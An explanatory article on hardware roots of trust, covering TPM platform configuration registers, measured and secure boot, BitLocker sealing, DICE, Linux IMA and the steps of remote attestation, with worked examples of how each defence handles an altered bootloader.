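# Hardware roots of trust, measured boot and remote attestation

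## What is a hardware root of trust, and why does a computer need one?

A hardware root of trust is a small component of a computer, usually a chip or some read-only code inside one, that people must trust to behave correctly because nothing beneath it checks it. It makes the first check when the machine starts, or keeps the keys and records that later checks depend on. This lets a computer stop altered software from starting, or record what started so that a remote party can examine it. The most common example is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip or firmware component that stores measurements and keys and signs reports. Firmware is software built into hardware, and it runs before the operating system does. According to the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM specification, most business laptops and servers now ship with a TPM.

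### The regress problem

Suppose a company wants to check that an employee's laptop is free of malicious software before letting it open confidential files. The company can't rely on the laptop's antivirus program, because an attacker who controls the laptop can replace that program with one that always displays "no threats found". The attacker can also replace any program added to check the antivirus program. Fredrikson, in *Lecture Notes on Trusted Computing*, considers giving the operating system a secret key so that it can sign a report on what is running. But operating systems are large and full of bugs, attackers routinely break into them, and anyone who breaks in gets the key too.

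Securing the network does not help either. Asokan and Paverd's *Remote Attestation* describes a sensor that transmits a temperature of 23.5 degrees. An authenticated channel prevents anyone from changing the number in transit, but malware on the sensor could still invent it, and the receiver would get the same message as if the reading were real.

The classic demonstration of how deep this problem goes is *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. Thompson modified the Unix C compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into the binary code a processor runs. Whenever the modified compiler compiled the login program, it inserted instructions that made the program accept an additional password known to Thompson. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so Thompson added a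 second modification. The C compiler is itself written in C and compiles its own new versions, so he made it insert both modifications whenever it compiled its own source. He compiled this version once, installed the binary, and deleted both modifications from the source. After that, every new compiler built with the installed binary still contained both modifications, even though the source code of the compiler and the login program showed no trace of them.

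Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force critique of Multics, an earlier operating system, and used the compiler only as an example. The trap could also be hidden in an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode, and it becomes harder to find at each lower level. Thompson wrote, "A well-installed microcode bug will be almost impossible to detect." Researchers later found a way to expose the compiler version by using a second compiler. Reading a program's source is not enough to know how it will behave, because its behaviour also depends on everything that built it and everything that runs it.

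### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

The explanation below relies mainly on four cryptographic tools. Suppose a software company releases a bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system when a computer starts.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called the file's hash or digest. For example, the widely used SHA-256 computes a 256-bit hash of the bootloader. Changing one character of the bootloader produces a completely different hash, and a sound hash function makes it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash. When a machine hashes code or data before using it, the resulting hash is called a measurement.

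A key pair is two linked numbers. The company keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The company combines the private key with the bootloader's hash to produce a digital signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches this exact file. A certificate is a signed document that ties a public key to a name. For example, a TPM's maker signs a certificate for a key inside each chip, so anyone with the maker's public key can tell a genuine TPM from a software imitation.

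Hashes and signatures reduce what we have to assume, but some assumptions remain. A program has to check the signature, and an attacker can replace it with one that accepts everything. The public key is also stored on the machine, where an attacker may replace it. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the company released. Thompson's login program would pass because the backdoor was in the file before anyone signed it.

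### Where the checking starts

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) gives a logic for deciding who is responsible for a request on a network. A program makes the request, an operating system loaded that program, and a machine started that operating system. The reasoning stops at the machine, which is the "base case". It holds a private key in permanent memory, and an administrator certifies the matching public key when the machine goes into service. The start-up code can be very small, because it only needs to compute a hash and contain the digest of one larger program, which handles the rest of the start-up.

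Lampson and colleagues also noted that only hardware could make the machine's private key readable just after a reset and then hide it until the next one. Without this protection, any operating system that the machine loaded could use the key to impersonate any other. More generally, the root is put in hardware because software with full control of a machine can rewrite other software but cannot rewrite read-only memory or extract a key that the circuits do not expose.

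The same reasoning became a working design at the University of Pennsylvania. Arbaugh, Farber and Smith (1996), in *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*, described AEGIS, a start-up process for the IBM PC in which each level of software checks the next before handing over control. Their conference paper, Arbaugh, Farber and Smith (1997), followed at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They wrote the ideal chain as a recurrence:

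$$I_0 = \text{True}, \qquad I_{i+1} = I_i \wedge V_i(L_{i+1})$$

Here, $I_i$ is true if level $i$ is intact, $L_{i+1}$ is the code of the next level up, and $V_i$ is the check that level $i$ runs on that code, by hashing it and comparing the result with a signed value. The symbol $\wedge$ means "and". So the operating system, at level 4, is intact if it passes its check and every level below it is intact. A real PC needed a more complicated formula, because its firmware calls each expansion card in turn and then takes control back. From benchmarks for a 90 MHz Pentium, Arbaugh and colleagues calculated that the checks would add about a sixth of a second to start-up.

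Every term in the recurrence is derived from something else except the first, which is an assumption. The designers assume that level 0, a small section of the firmware plus an added memory card, is intact. Level 0 does run a checksum over its own contents, but this is a test for faulty memory chips, and an attacker who could rewrite level 0 could also rewrite the test.

When engineers call such a component "trusted", they mean only that the system relies on it. *RATS Arch & Terms* (Birkholz, 2023), a reference document for internet engineers, distinguishes trust from trustworthiness: "Trust is a choice one makes about another system", while trustworthiness is a quality of that system, which may or may not justify the choice. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must be sound for a security claim to hold. Adding a component to the TCB doesn't make that component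 safer. Arbaugh and colleagues complained that designers of secure operating systems had dismissed the start-up problem by declaring the start-up code part of the TCB. They thought this gave users a false sense of security. A smaller TCB is better because there is less to get wrong and less to inspect.

Industry soon took up the idea. On 11 October 1999 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance to write a common security standard for PC hardware, citing online commerce as the reason. *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance Invites Companies to Join* (Metzger, 1999), a copy of the press release sent to a cryptography mailing list, quotes David Farber, one of the three designers of AEGIS, in support. *IBM Industry Group Unveil Secure Platform* (McConnell, 2001) reported that by January 2001 the alliance had a 1.0 specification and over a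 hundred more members, and that IBM was already fitting encryption chips to its NetVista desktops. The Trusted Computing Group replaced the alliance in April 2003 and adopted its specifications (Fisher, 2003, *Trusted Computing Group Forms*). TPM 1.2 followed in 2004 and the redesigned TPM 2.0 in 2014. The current version of the group's *TPM 2.0 Library* dates from March 2026 and adds algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers.

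### Three roots

The Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) divides the root of trust by function.

- The **root of trust for measurement** takes the first measurement. Right after a reset it hashes the first piece of ordinary start-up code, before that code runs.
- The **root of trust for storage** keeps measurements and keys where later software cannot alter them at will.
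- The **root of trust for reporting** certifies that the measurements in a report are authentic, by signing them.

(The group also lists a root of trust for identity, which proves that a device is the one it claims to be.) The division is useful because the roots fail differently. If the measurement root records a false hash, the storage and reporting roots will preserve and sign it. If the storage root fails, malware can erase its own traces. If the signing key leaks, an attacker can use a computer without a TPM to produce any report. Fredrikson notes that a single leaked key is enough to undermine the whole scheme until someone revokes it.

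On an ordinary PC, the TPM provides the roots of trust for storage and reporting. It cannot provide the root of trust for measurement, because it cannot inspect the rest of the machine and only receives what other components send it. The measurement root is typically the first block of the PC's firmware, but in practice it includes more. A processor may need to load microcode and set up its memory controller before it can hash anything, and users must take those steps on trust too. The Trusted Computing Group lets each manufacturer decide what belongs in the measurement root, so the standard specifies it less than the other two roots, even though they depend on it.

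Some companies have moved the first check into a separate chip. *Securing the Boot Process* describes Google's Titan, which sits between the processor and the memory that holds the start-up firmware. Titan keeps the processor switched off until it has verified that firmware. The processor's first instruction has therefore been checked before it runs, though Titan's own read-only code still has to be trusted without a check.

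Nobody can repair read-only code. AEGIS used the MD5 hash function, a reasonable choice in 1996. The Trusted Computing Group now cites MD5 as no longer secure, but a measurement root with MD5 in its read-only code would keep using it for the life of the machine. Manufacturers may instead make the root updatable, provided that nobody can change it without their authorisation. They can then fix bugs, but users must also rely on the manufacturer's update key.

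### One altered bootloader, three defences

In the laptop example, an attacker has gained full control of the operating system and replaced the bootloader with one that loads the operating system as usual but also installs a program that copies passwords. The user then restarts the machine.

Under secure boot, the firmware checks the bootloader before running it. UEFI Secure Boot, the version common on PCs, accepts a file if it has a valid signature from an accepted source or if its hash is on an approved list, but rejects any file on a forbidden list. The altered bootloader no longer matches the company's signature, so the firmware does not run it. This defence is local and immediate, but it also lets an attacker put the laptop out of action by corrupting one byte. AEGIS therefore fetched a sound copy of the failed component from its memory card or a network host, and then restarted.

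Measured boot does not stop an altered bootloader from running. The firmware hashes the bootloader, sends the hash to the TPM, and starts the bootloader anyway. The attacker's code is then in control and can send the TPM any further measurements, but it cannot remove the bootloader's hash, because the TPM lets software add to the record but not set it to a chosen value. The firmware must therefore record the hash before it starts the bootloader. If the firmware itself were malicious, it could record the hash of the genuine bootloader and then start the altered one, and the record would look normal.

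The user sees nothing unusual because the attacker now controls the screen, so the record has to be checked from outside the laptop. This is the purpose of remote attestation. When the laptop requests a confidential file, the company's server sends it a nonce, a random number used once. The TPM signs the nonce together with the recorded measurements, and the server checks the signature and compares the measurements with those it expects from approved software. The bootloader's hash doesn't match any of the expected values, so the server withholds the file. Attestation has protected only that file, and the attacker's program is still running on the laptop and copying passwords. Protecting the file also depends on the server acting on the result. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* warns that a verifier which only logs results where nobody looks has no effect on security.

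If the company released and signed a bootloader with a serious flaw, it would get through all three defences, because its signature would be valid and its hash would be on the server's list. Fredrikson points out that the hash depends on the bytes of the code and carries no information about how the code behaves.

### Three adversaries

How well these mechanisms protect a computer depends on who is attacking it. Three adversaries recur in the following chapters, and a defence that works against one may be useless against another.

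An adversary with **software control** can run any program on the machine, including the operating system, but cannot touch the hardware. The attacker with the altered bootloader is an example. Roots of trust exist mainly to defend against this adversary, and when they fail to do so, the cause is a mistake in design or code. An adversary who can only intercept network traffic is weaker still, and the usual defenses are signatures and nonces.

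An adversary with **physical access** can replace chips or attach probes to the wiring. AEGIS explicitly excluded this adversary by assuming an attacker "unable or unwilling to replace the motherboard or BIOS", the BIOS being the PC's start-up firmware. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that when the TPM is a separate chip, an attacker can probe the connection between it and the code that takes the measurements, which is much harder when both are on one piece of silicon. The physical adversary may be a thief, but may also be the machine's owner or a data centre that rents it out. People often want remote attestation most when they have doubts about whoever holds the hardware.

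The **maker of the hardware** is the hardest of the three to guard against. The maker designs the circuits, writes the microcode and signs the certificates that identify genuine chips. If the key pair is well designed, the maker may never learn a device's private key, but it could still certify a fake device as genuine. Even if the maker is honest, a thief who steals its signing key, or a government that compels its use, could do the same. Thompson suggested in 1984 that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software than any statement that the software is clean. A hardware root of trust reduces the number of people who must be trusted, but its makers are still among them.

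## How does a computer record which software it started?

In the laptop example, the attacker could not erase the TPM's record of the altered bootloader. The TPM keeps such records in platform configuration registers (PCRs), and a typical TPM has 24 of them. Software can change the registers that record start-up only by extending them, which means mixing a new measurement into the existing value.

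### The extend rule

To extend a register, the TPM replaces its value as follows:

$$\text{PCR}_{\text{new}} = H(\text{PCR}_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, $m$ is the new measurement, and $\|$ joins two values end to end. A reset sets the register to zero. If the machine then starts three components with measurements $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$, the register ends up holding

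$$H(H(H(0 \,\|\, m_1) \,\|\, m_2) \,\|\, m_3)$$

The register stays the same length however many measurements go into it.

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this simplified example uses two-digit numbers. To extend the register, the computer writes the old value and the measurement side by side as one four-digit number, divides by 97, and keeps the remainder. Suppose the measurements are 41 for the firmware, 17 for the bootloader and 58 for the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. The register goes from 00 to 41, then to 43 (the remainder of 4117), then to 90 (the remainder of 4358).

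| What the laptop starts | Measurements in order | Register after each step |
|---|---|---|
| The expected software | 41, 17, 58 | 41, 43, **90** |
| An altered bootloader | 41, 62, 58 | 41, 88, **31** |
| The kernel before the bootloader | 41, 58, 17 | 41, 84, **75** |

When the altered bootloader gains control, the register already holds 88. The attacker wants to return it to 43 so that the kernel's measurement will produce the expected 90. With the toy rule, the bootloader only has to send the TPM a false measurement of 70, because 8870 leaves a remainder of 43. SHA-256 has no such shortcut, so the attacker would need about $2^{256}$ guesses to find a measurement that turns the current value into the expected one. Restarting the laptop resets the register to zero, but the firmware then measures the altered bootloader again before running it.

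A large quantum computer would cut the work to about $2^{128}$ steps, which is still too many to carry out. D'Onghia and Lioy (2026), in *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*, nevertheless recommend longer hashes such as SHA-384 or SHA-512 for measured boot. A TPM can hold a separate set of PCRs, called a bank, for each hash function, and the firmware extends every enabled bank.

### From power-on to the kernel

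The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) lays down which measurement goes into which register. PCRs 0 to 7 belong to the firmware and 8 to 15 to the operating system. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, a guide to the open-source firmware code behind many PCs, gives a rule of thumb for the firmware's share: even-numbered registers hold code and odd-numbered ones hold configuration. On a Linux laptop, the sequence runs roughly like this:

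1. **The first firmware block.** After a reset, the processor runs a small block of firmware, which is the root of trust for measurement. It extends its own version identifier into PCR 0.
2. **The rest of the built-in firmware.** The first block hashes the remaining firmware from the PC's maker, also into PCR 0. Settings and the boot order go into PCR 1.
3. **The secure boot policy.** The firmware measures whether secure boot is on, and which keys and lists it uses, into PCR 7.
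4. **Plug-in cards.** A network or graphics card can carry its own start-up driver. The firmware hashes each driver into PCR 2 before running it, and the related configuration into PCR 3.
5. **The bootloader.** The firmware extends a fixed "separator" value to mark the end of its own preparations. It then hashes the bootloader into PCR 4 and the disk's partition table into PCR 5.
6. **The kernel.** Many Linux systems start with shim, a small program that loads the main bootloader, GRUB, and measures it into PCR 4. GRUB measures the commands it runs into PCR 8 and every file it reads, including the kernel, into PCR 9.

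If the firmware fails to take one of its early measurements, the specification requires it to extend an error value into PCRs 0 to 7, so that they no longer match any approved state. If it can't do that, it must cut off access to the TPM, restart, or shut the machine down.

The registers are useful only if the same software gives the same values every time. The firmware therefore hashes a program as it was on disk, before adjusting its internal addresses to match where it was loaded in memory. TianoCore's rules also exclude anything that varies from one start to the next, such as the clock or the fan speed, and anything that identifies a particular machine, such as a serial number. Manufacturers don't always comply, and UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry*, Linux developers' list of what uses each register, notes that PCR 1 typically contains serial numbers.

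Step 1 is the weak point. coreboot's *Measured Boot*, the documentation of another open-source firmware project, describes a first block that measures itself, so an attacker who replaced the block could make the replacement report the genuine block's hash. Intel responded with Boot Guard, and AMD with a similar feature. Both check the first block's signature using code that the processor has validated. Boot Guard was also meant to take the first measurement itself. According to coreboot, nobody deployed that mode, though Intel's list of register contents includes Boot Guard measurements in PCR 0. Where only the signature check is in use, the hardware verifies who signed the first block, but the block still reports its own measurement.

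### The event log

A final value of 31 shows that something differed from the expected start-up, but not what differed. So each time the firmware extends a register, it also adds an entry to an event log with the register's number, the measurement and a short description. The sample log in the coreboot documentation has twenty entries, including one for the processor's microcode and one for each stage of the firmware.

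The log sits in ordinary memory, where malware can edit it. A verifier, the party that appraises the record, can still detect tampering by replaying the log. The verifier starts with a register at zero, extends it with each logged measurement in order, and compares the result with the value that the TPM reports and signs. If an attacker changes the laptop's log to 41, 17, 58, the replay gives 90, but the TPM reports 31, so the log is false. Deleting or reordering entries also causes a mismatch. If the attacker leaves the true entries of 41, 62 and 58 in place, the replay matches, but the verifier then finds that no approved bootloader has the measurement 62.

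The log's descriptions of software are less reliable than its hashes. The Trusted Computing Group calls a label such as "GRUB version 2.06" a hint. A program's measurement covers the program's bytes but not the label beside it, so an attacker could change the label without changing the result of replaying the log. The verifier therefore has to identify software by its hash.

In most coreboot configurations, the first stage of firmware runs before the TPM is ready, so it stores its measurements in the log and sends them to the TPM later. Malicious code that runs in between could change the measurements before they reach the TPM.

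### Secure boot's lists

Measurement alone would let the altered bootloader run. Secure boot refuses it by consulting four variables in the firmware's storage, which the NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes:

- The **allowed list** (db) holds the certificates and hashes of software that may start.
- The **revocation list** (dbx) holds the certificates and hashes of software that must not start.
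- The **key exchange keys** (KEK) authorise changes to the two lists.
- The **platform key** (PK), of which each machine has only one, authorises changes to the key exchange keys.

The PC's maker installs all of these before sale. They usually include Microsoft's certificates, some of which date from 2011 and are close to expiring.

The revocation list blocks bootloaders that were properly signed but turned out to have a serious flaw. Once someone with a key exchange key adds such a bootloader's hash to the list, the firmware stops accepting it. Until then the laptop will run it, and attackers have used such bootloaders to get past secure boot.

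Secure boot on real PCs is less strict than D'Onghia and Lioy describe, with a single failed signature halting the whole start-up. According to the NSA, the firmware refuses to run the rejected file, but the machine may still start if that file isn't essential. In fast-start modes, the firmware may not check files that it uses often or that haven't changed. Once the bootloader is running, it is responsible for checking the kernel.

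Secure boot also cannot prove to anyone outside the laptop that it is on, so the firmware measures the lists into PCR 7, along with the entry that approved each file. A verifier can then tell whether secure boot was on and whose software it would accept. The NSA warns administrators not to assume that secure boot is on just because a machine encrypts its disk or reports TPM measurements, since both work without it.

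PCR 4 records the bootloader file's hash, so it changes with every new version. PCR 7 stays the same as long as the same certificate approves the file and the lists don't change. PCR 7 is therefore much easier to predict, but its value doesn't distinguish the latest bootloader from an old, flawed one with the same signer.

### Sealing a secret to a PCR state

A computer can also use its PCRs without an outside verifier. In sealing, the TPM encrypts a secret and releases it only when selected PCRs hold specified values.

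BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, has the TPM seal the volume master key, which unlocks everything else. According to SCRT's *A Deep Dive into TPM-based BitLocker Drive Encryption* (2023), the sealed key is stored on the disk itself, next to a digest of the expected PCR state. At the next start-up, the TPM unseals the key only if the registers match, and Windows then starts without a disk password. A thief who moves the disk to another computer can't unseal the key without the original TPM. Starting the laptop from a USB stick with a different operating system also fails, because it changes the registers.

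A TPM has so many PCRs because of sealing. A verifier with an event log could work with just a few, because the log lists every component separately. But the TPM doesn't use the log when it unseals a secret; it only checks whether the PCR values match. The Trusted Computing Group therefore grouped similar components into the same register, so that the owner can seal a key to the components that matter and ignore the rest.

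Legitimate updates also change PCRs. A firmware update changes PCR 0, a new bootloader changes PCR 4, repartitioning the disk changes PCR 5, and new secure boot certificates change PCR 7. After such a change, the TPM does not release the disk's encryption key, even for the laptop's owner, and BitLocker asks for a recovery key that many owners have never seen.

By default BitLocker uses PCR 7 and PCR 11, and Windows reserves PCR 11 for controlling access to the key. According to an answer on Microsoft's support forum, the alternative set of 0, 2, 4 and 11 is more sensitive to firmware changes. Windows can also suspend BitLocker before an update. Microsoft explains that the disk stays encrypted, but Windows protects the volume master key only with a "clear key" stored unencrypted on the disk. Anyone who takes the laptop during that time can read everything on it. Updating without suspending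 BitLocker can lock owners out. Dell's *System Triggers a BitLocker Recovery After Updating the BIOS to Version 1.2.0* describes three laptop models on which owners could see the recovery screen because Windows Update installed new firmware without suspending BitLocker first. Installing the same update with Dell's own tool caused no trouble.

On Linux, the owner can seal a disk key to a public key instead of to one fixed PCR value. The TPM then accepts any PCR state that the holder of the matching private key has signed. A software supplier can calculate the value a new kernel will produce, sign it, and ship the signature with the update. The UAPI Group's registry recommends PCR 11 for this on Linux, where it covers only the fixed parts of the kernel image and is therefore easy to calculate. Systemd, the program that manages start-up on most Linux systems, also extends PCR 11 with a short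 phrase at each milestone. The owner can use this to make the disk key available only early in start-up, so that malware arriving later cannot get it from the TPM.

### Starting the record afresh

The record described so far begins at a reset, with the first block of firmware. Engineers call this a static root of trust for measurement. Its drawback is that the chain is long. To approve the laptop's kernel, a verifier also has to approve the firmware, the drivers on every plug-in card and the bootloader, since any of them could have tampered with the software that loaded after it.

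A dynamic root of trust lets the machine begin measuring again after it has started. A bootloader or operating system places the code it will launch in memory, then runs a special processor instruction, which is SENTER on Intel chips with Trusted Execution Technology (TXT) and SKINIT on AMD chips. The processor stops whatever else is running, clears a separate group of registers, and ensures that the new code is recorded before it takes control.

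| | Static root | Dynamic root |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring begins | At a reset | When software runs SENTER or SKINIT |
| How often | Once per power cycle | As often as software asks |
| Where the chain starts | The first firmware block | The processor |
| Registers | PCRs 0–15 | PCRs 17–22 |

TPMs use localities, which are privilege levels attached to each command, to prevent malware from imitating this by clearing PCR 17 and sending in the hash of a trusted program. Ordinary software sends its commands at locality 0, which cannot reset PCR 17. On Intel machines, the chipset opens the higher localities only after confirming with the processor that SENTER ran.

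Launching a kernel dynamically shortens the list of things a verifier has to trust. The verifier has much less need to know which network card the laptop has or what the card's driver did at start-up. However, part of the boot firmware stays resident in system management mode, which the processor enters without the operating system's involvement, and that code may still be able to interfere.

### DICE: keys that depend on the code

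A cheap temperature sensor may have no room for a TPM. For such devices, the Trusted Computing Group designed the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), which needs very little extra circuitry and has no registers to extend. DICE makes the device's secrets depend on the code it runs, so altered code gets different secrets.

Each device contains a unique device secret, which only the DICE hardware can read. At power-on, DICE hashes the first piece of changeable code and combines that hash with the device secret. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) names the result the compound device identifier. DICE passes it to the first piece of code and then blocks all access to the device secret until the next reset. That code does the same for the next layer, and so on:

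$$s_1 = F(\text{UDS}, H(L_1)), \qquad s_{i+1} = F(s_i, H(L_{i+1}))$$

UDS is the unique device secret, $L_i$ is the code of layer $i$, $s_i$ is the secret that layer $i$ receives, and $F$ is a one-way function, so nobody can feasibly work out its inputs from its output. Each layer erases its own secret before handing over control, as Electronic Design's *Establishing Unique Identity and Security for Cost-Sensitive Embedded Products* describes.

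Suppose the sensor has a bootloader, $L_1$, and a measuring program, $L_2$, which derives a key pair from $s_2$ and uses it to sign temperature readings. If an attacker alters the measuring program, the bootloader hashes the altered program at the next start-up and gives it a different $s_2$. Its key pair is then different too, so the server that collects the readings receives signatures from a key it has no record of. The altered program cannot calculate the old $s_2$, because the bootloader has already erased $s_1$.

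Altering the bootloader would change the secrets of both layers, even if the measuring program stayed the same. Legitimate updates also change secrets, so the sensor needs a new certificate after each one. But if a bug in the measuring program leaks $s_2$, fixing the bug changes the program's hash, which automatically gives the repaired program a secret that the attacker doesn't have. The server must still stop accepting the old key. A leak of $s_1$ from the bootloader is more serious, because anyone who knows $s_1$ can calculate $s_2$ for any measuring program, including the genuine one.

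A computer can use both DICE and a TPM. The Trusted Computing Group gives the example of a server that uses a TPM for the operating system's secrets, while its disk and network controllers use DICE to check their own firmware.

### Measuring programs after start-up

The start-up record ends once the kernel is running, but most of the software people use, and most malware, starts later. In *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture*, Sailer, Zhang and colleagues (2004) extended the record to ordinary programs on Linux. Their design, known as IMA, later became part of the Linux kernel.

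A bootloader always runs before the kernel, but programs start in whatever order users and services need them. The final PCR value is therefore unpredictable, and sealing a secret to it is impractical. IMA relies instead on a log, an ordered list of measurements kept by the kernel, whose first entry summarises the start-up registers. Before the kernel lets a program, a shared library or a kernel module run, it hashes the file, adds the hash to the list, and extends a PCR (PCR 10 on current systems). A verifier replays the list just as it replays the firmware's event log.

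Hashing every file each time it loads would be slow, so the kernel keeps a record of which files it has measured. It marks a file as possibly changed if someone opens it for writing, or if it is on a network drive that the kernel can't monitor. The kernel rehashes only marked files, and it adds an entry only if the contents are new.

An administrator, or an attacker with administrator privileges, could try to get around this by writing directly to the disk or to the kernel's memory. IMA doesn't block the attempt, but it extends the PCR with a random number and discards the number, so the list can't match the register until the machine restarts. A harmless but unusual action can therefore make an uncompromised machine fail its check.

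Sailer and colleagues tested the system with lrk5, a well-known rootkit (a set of tools for hiding an intruder's presence). Before the attack, entry 110 in the list was the genuine `syslogd`, the program that records system events. The rootkit replaced this program with its own version but could not prevent the kernel from recording the replacement, so a second `syslogd` with a different hash appeared at entry 525.

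They also measured the delay that IMA added each time a program loaded a file, on a desktop PC with a 2.4 GHz Pentium processor:

| What the kernel has to do | Added time |
|---|---|
| Nothing new: the file is unchanged | 0.08 microseconds |
| Hash the file again and find the same contents | about 2.5 microseconds |
| Hash a new file, add an entry and extend the TPM | about 5,400 microseconds |

The test file was only two bytes long, so these figures leave out nearly all of the hashing time, which was about 13 milliseconds for a one-megabyte file. But more than 99.9% of loads were of the first kind. A workstation used for writing, programming and browsing collected about 500 entries, and a typical web server about 250. At 5.4 milliseconds each, 500 TPM operations take less than three seconds. By comparison, Terra, a contemporary system that hashed disk blocks instead of files, produced about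 20 megabytes of hashes for a four-gigabyte virtual machine, and the verifier could learn little from a changed block about which program had changed.

IMA's coverage depends on what the kernel can recognise as a program. When a user runs a script, the kernel recognises the interpreter as a program but treats the script as an ordinary file. Sailer and colleagues modified the bash shell to report its scripts for measurement, and left other interpreters, such as Perl and Java, for later. Data is even harder to verify. A web server's behaviour depends on its database and the requests it receives, and a verifier can't list in advance the hash of every acceptable request, such as an order for a book.

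IMA also measures a file when it loads, not while it runs. Asokan and Paverd point out that such measurements miss return-oriented programming, in which an attacker takes over a running program by combining fragments of its own code. If someone did this to a web server an hour after it started, no new file would load, and the server's entry in the list would still show the genuine program.

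## How can a distant party check that record, and what does the check show?

The company's server has to decide whether the laptop's record is acceptable. It can't read the TPM directly, because every message between them passes through the laptop's own software, which may be malicious. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) calls this the "Lying Endpoint" problem. The guide is for routers and switches, but most of the steps are the same for a laptop.

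### A quote, message by message

Engineers call a TPM's signed report on its registers a quote. The exchange goes like this:

1. **Request.** The server sends the laptop a fresh nonce and a list of the PCRs it wants to see, for example 0, 2, 4 and 7.
2. **Signing.** The laptop's software hands both to the TPM. The TPM hashes the listed registers together, puts the result in a short message with the nonce, and signs the message with its attestation key, a private key that never leaves the chip.
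3. **Reply.** The laptop returns the quote, the event log and a certificate for the attestation key.
4. **Checking the signature.** The server checks the certificate and the signature. It also checks that the nonce and the list of registers are the ones it sent.
5. **Replaying the log.** The server replays the event log and hashes the resulting register values together. If the result differs from the digest in the quote, the log is false or incomplete.
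6. **Comparing.** The server looks up the logged measurements among its reference values, the measurements it expects from approved software.

In symbols, the TPM computes

$$d = H(\text{PCR}_0 \,\|\, \text{PCR}_2 \,\|\, \text{PCR}_4 \,\|\, \text{PCR}_7), \qquad \sigma = \text{Sign}_{AK}(\text{header}, n, t, L, d)$$

where $AK$ is the attestation key, $n$ is the nonce and $L$ is the list of registers. The remaining fields, $t$, include the TPM's clock, a count of its resets and its firmware version, according to *TPM2 Quote*, a technical note on the format. The reset count lets the server tell whether the laptop has restarted since its last quote.

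Each signed field prevents a particular attack. Without the nonce, malware could save a quote from Monday, when the laptop was clean, and send it again on Tuesday. Without the list, malware could reset a debugging register to zero, which any program may do, extend it with the genuine bootloader's measurements, and present the result as PCR 4.

The fixed header at the start of a quote stops malware from writing its own quote and having the TPM sign it. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), every message the TPM generates starts with this header, and the TPM will not use an attestation key to sign an outside message that starts with it. This protection only works if the server checks for the header.

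Step 6 is often the hardest in practice, because someone has to supply the reference values. In *What does Remote Attestation buy you?*, a set of slides for Linux developers, Garrett complained that some manufacturers published only a final value for PCR 0, in a README file. PCR 0 combines several measurements, so a verifier can't tell from the final value alone which one has changed.

A supplier can publish one correct value for each version of the start-up code, but Fedorkow and colleagues note that the verifier may need signed hashes for thousands of files to check programs that start later. Some measurements will be known to be good, some known to be bad, and some unknown, and the administrator has to decide what to do about each. If the log shows that a machine started from a removable drive, one administrator may treat it as a security violation and another as an authorised repair.

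The server could instead accept any software from an approved signer, if the machine records who signed it. The server then has fewer values to maintain, but approved signers sometimes release flawed code. The Trusted Computing Group therefore suggests recording both the signer and the hash, so that the server can accept a supplier's software in general and still reject a bad version.

### Tying two keys to one chip

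An attacker can generate a key pair in ordinary software and use it to sign any quote, so the server needs proof that the attestation key is inside a genuine TPM. That proof starts from the endorsement key, which is unique to each TPM and certified by the manufacturer.

Most endorsement keys can decrypt messages but cannot sign them, so the TPM creates a separate attestation key for quotes. A procedure called credential activation then shows that both keys are in the same chip. Google's *Credential Activation*, a guide that accompanies the company's open-source attestation software, calls it "a poorly documented TPM concept". It works as follows:

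1. The laptop sends the server its endorsement certificate and the public half of the attestation key, with a list of that key's properties, such as whether it can leave the chip.
2. The server checks the certificate and the properties. It then encrypts a random secret to the endorsement key and ties the package to the attestation key's name, which is a hash of the key's public half and properties.
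3. The TPM decrypts the package with the endorsement key. It releases the secret only if a key with exactly that name is loaded in the same TPM.
4. The laptop returns the secret, and the server can now certify the attestation key.

Suppose an attacker has a genuine TPM and an attestation key made in software. The TPM can decrypt the package, but it does not release the secret because it has no key with the right name. Importing the software key into the TPM doesn't help either, because the server requires a key that is permanently confined to that chip, and an imported key cannot have this property.

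The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile for TPM Family 2.0* (2024) adds templates for endorsement keys that can sign. Such a key can certify an attestation key directly, without an encrypted challenge.

The TPM also runs its own firmware, which may have flaws. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) therefore describes how to check the TPM's firmware version before certifying an attestation key. Some TPMs have an endorsement key that changes whenever their firmware changes, much as DICE gives altered code different secrets.

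A genuine TPM could still be attached to the wrong computer. The computer's maker can sign a platform certificate vouching that the TPM is connected to the code that takes the first measurement. In his slides, Garrett describes support for these certificates as poor. Even with a certificate, the server must separately confirm that the quote comes from the machine at the other end of the connection.

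### Roles and message patterns

So far, one server has both checked the quote and handed out the file. Large organisations usually separate these jobs. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) provides a common vocabulary for the separate roles. It is RFC 9334 of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards.

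| Role | What it does | In the laptop example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The laptop and its TPM |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and signs a result | The company's attestation service |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The file server |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can produce sound evidence | The TPM's maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The suppliers of the firmware and operating system |

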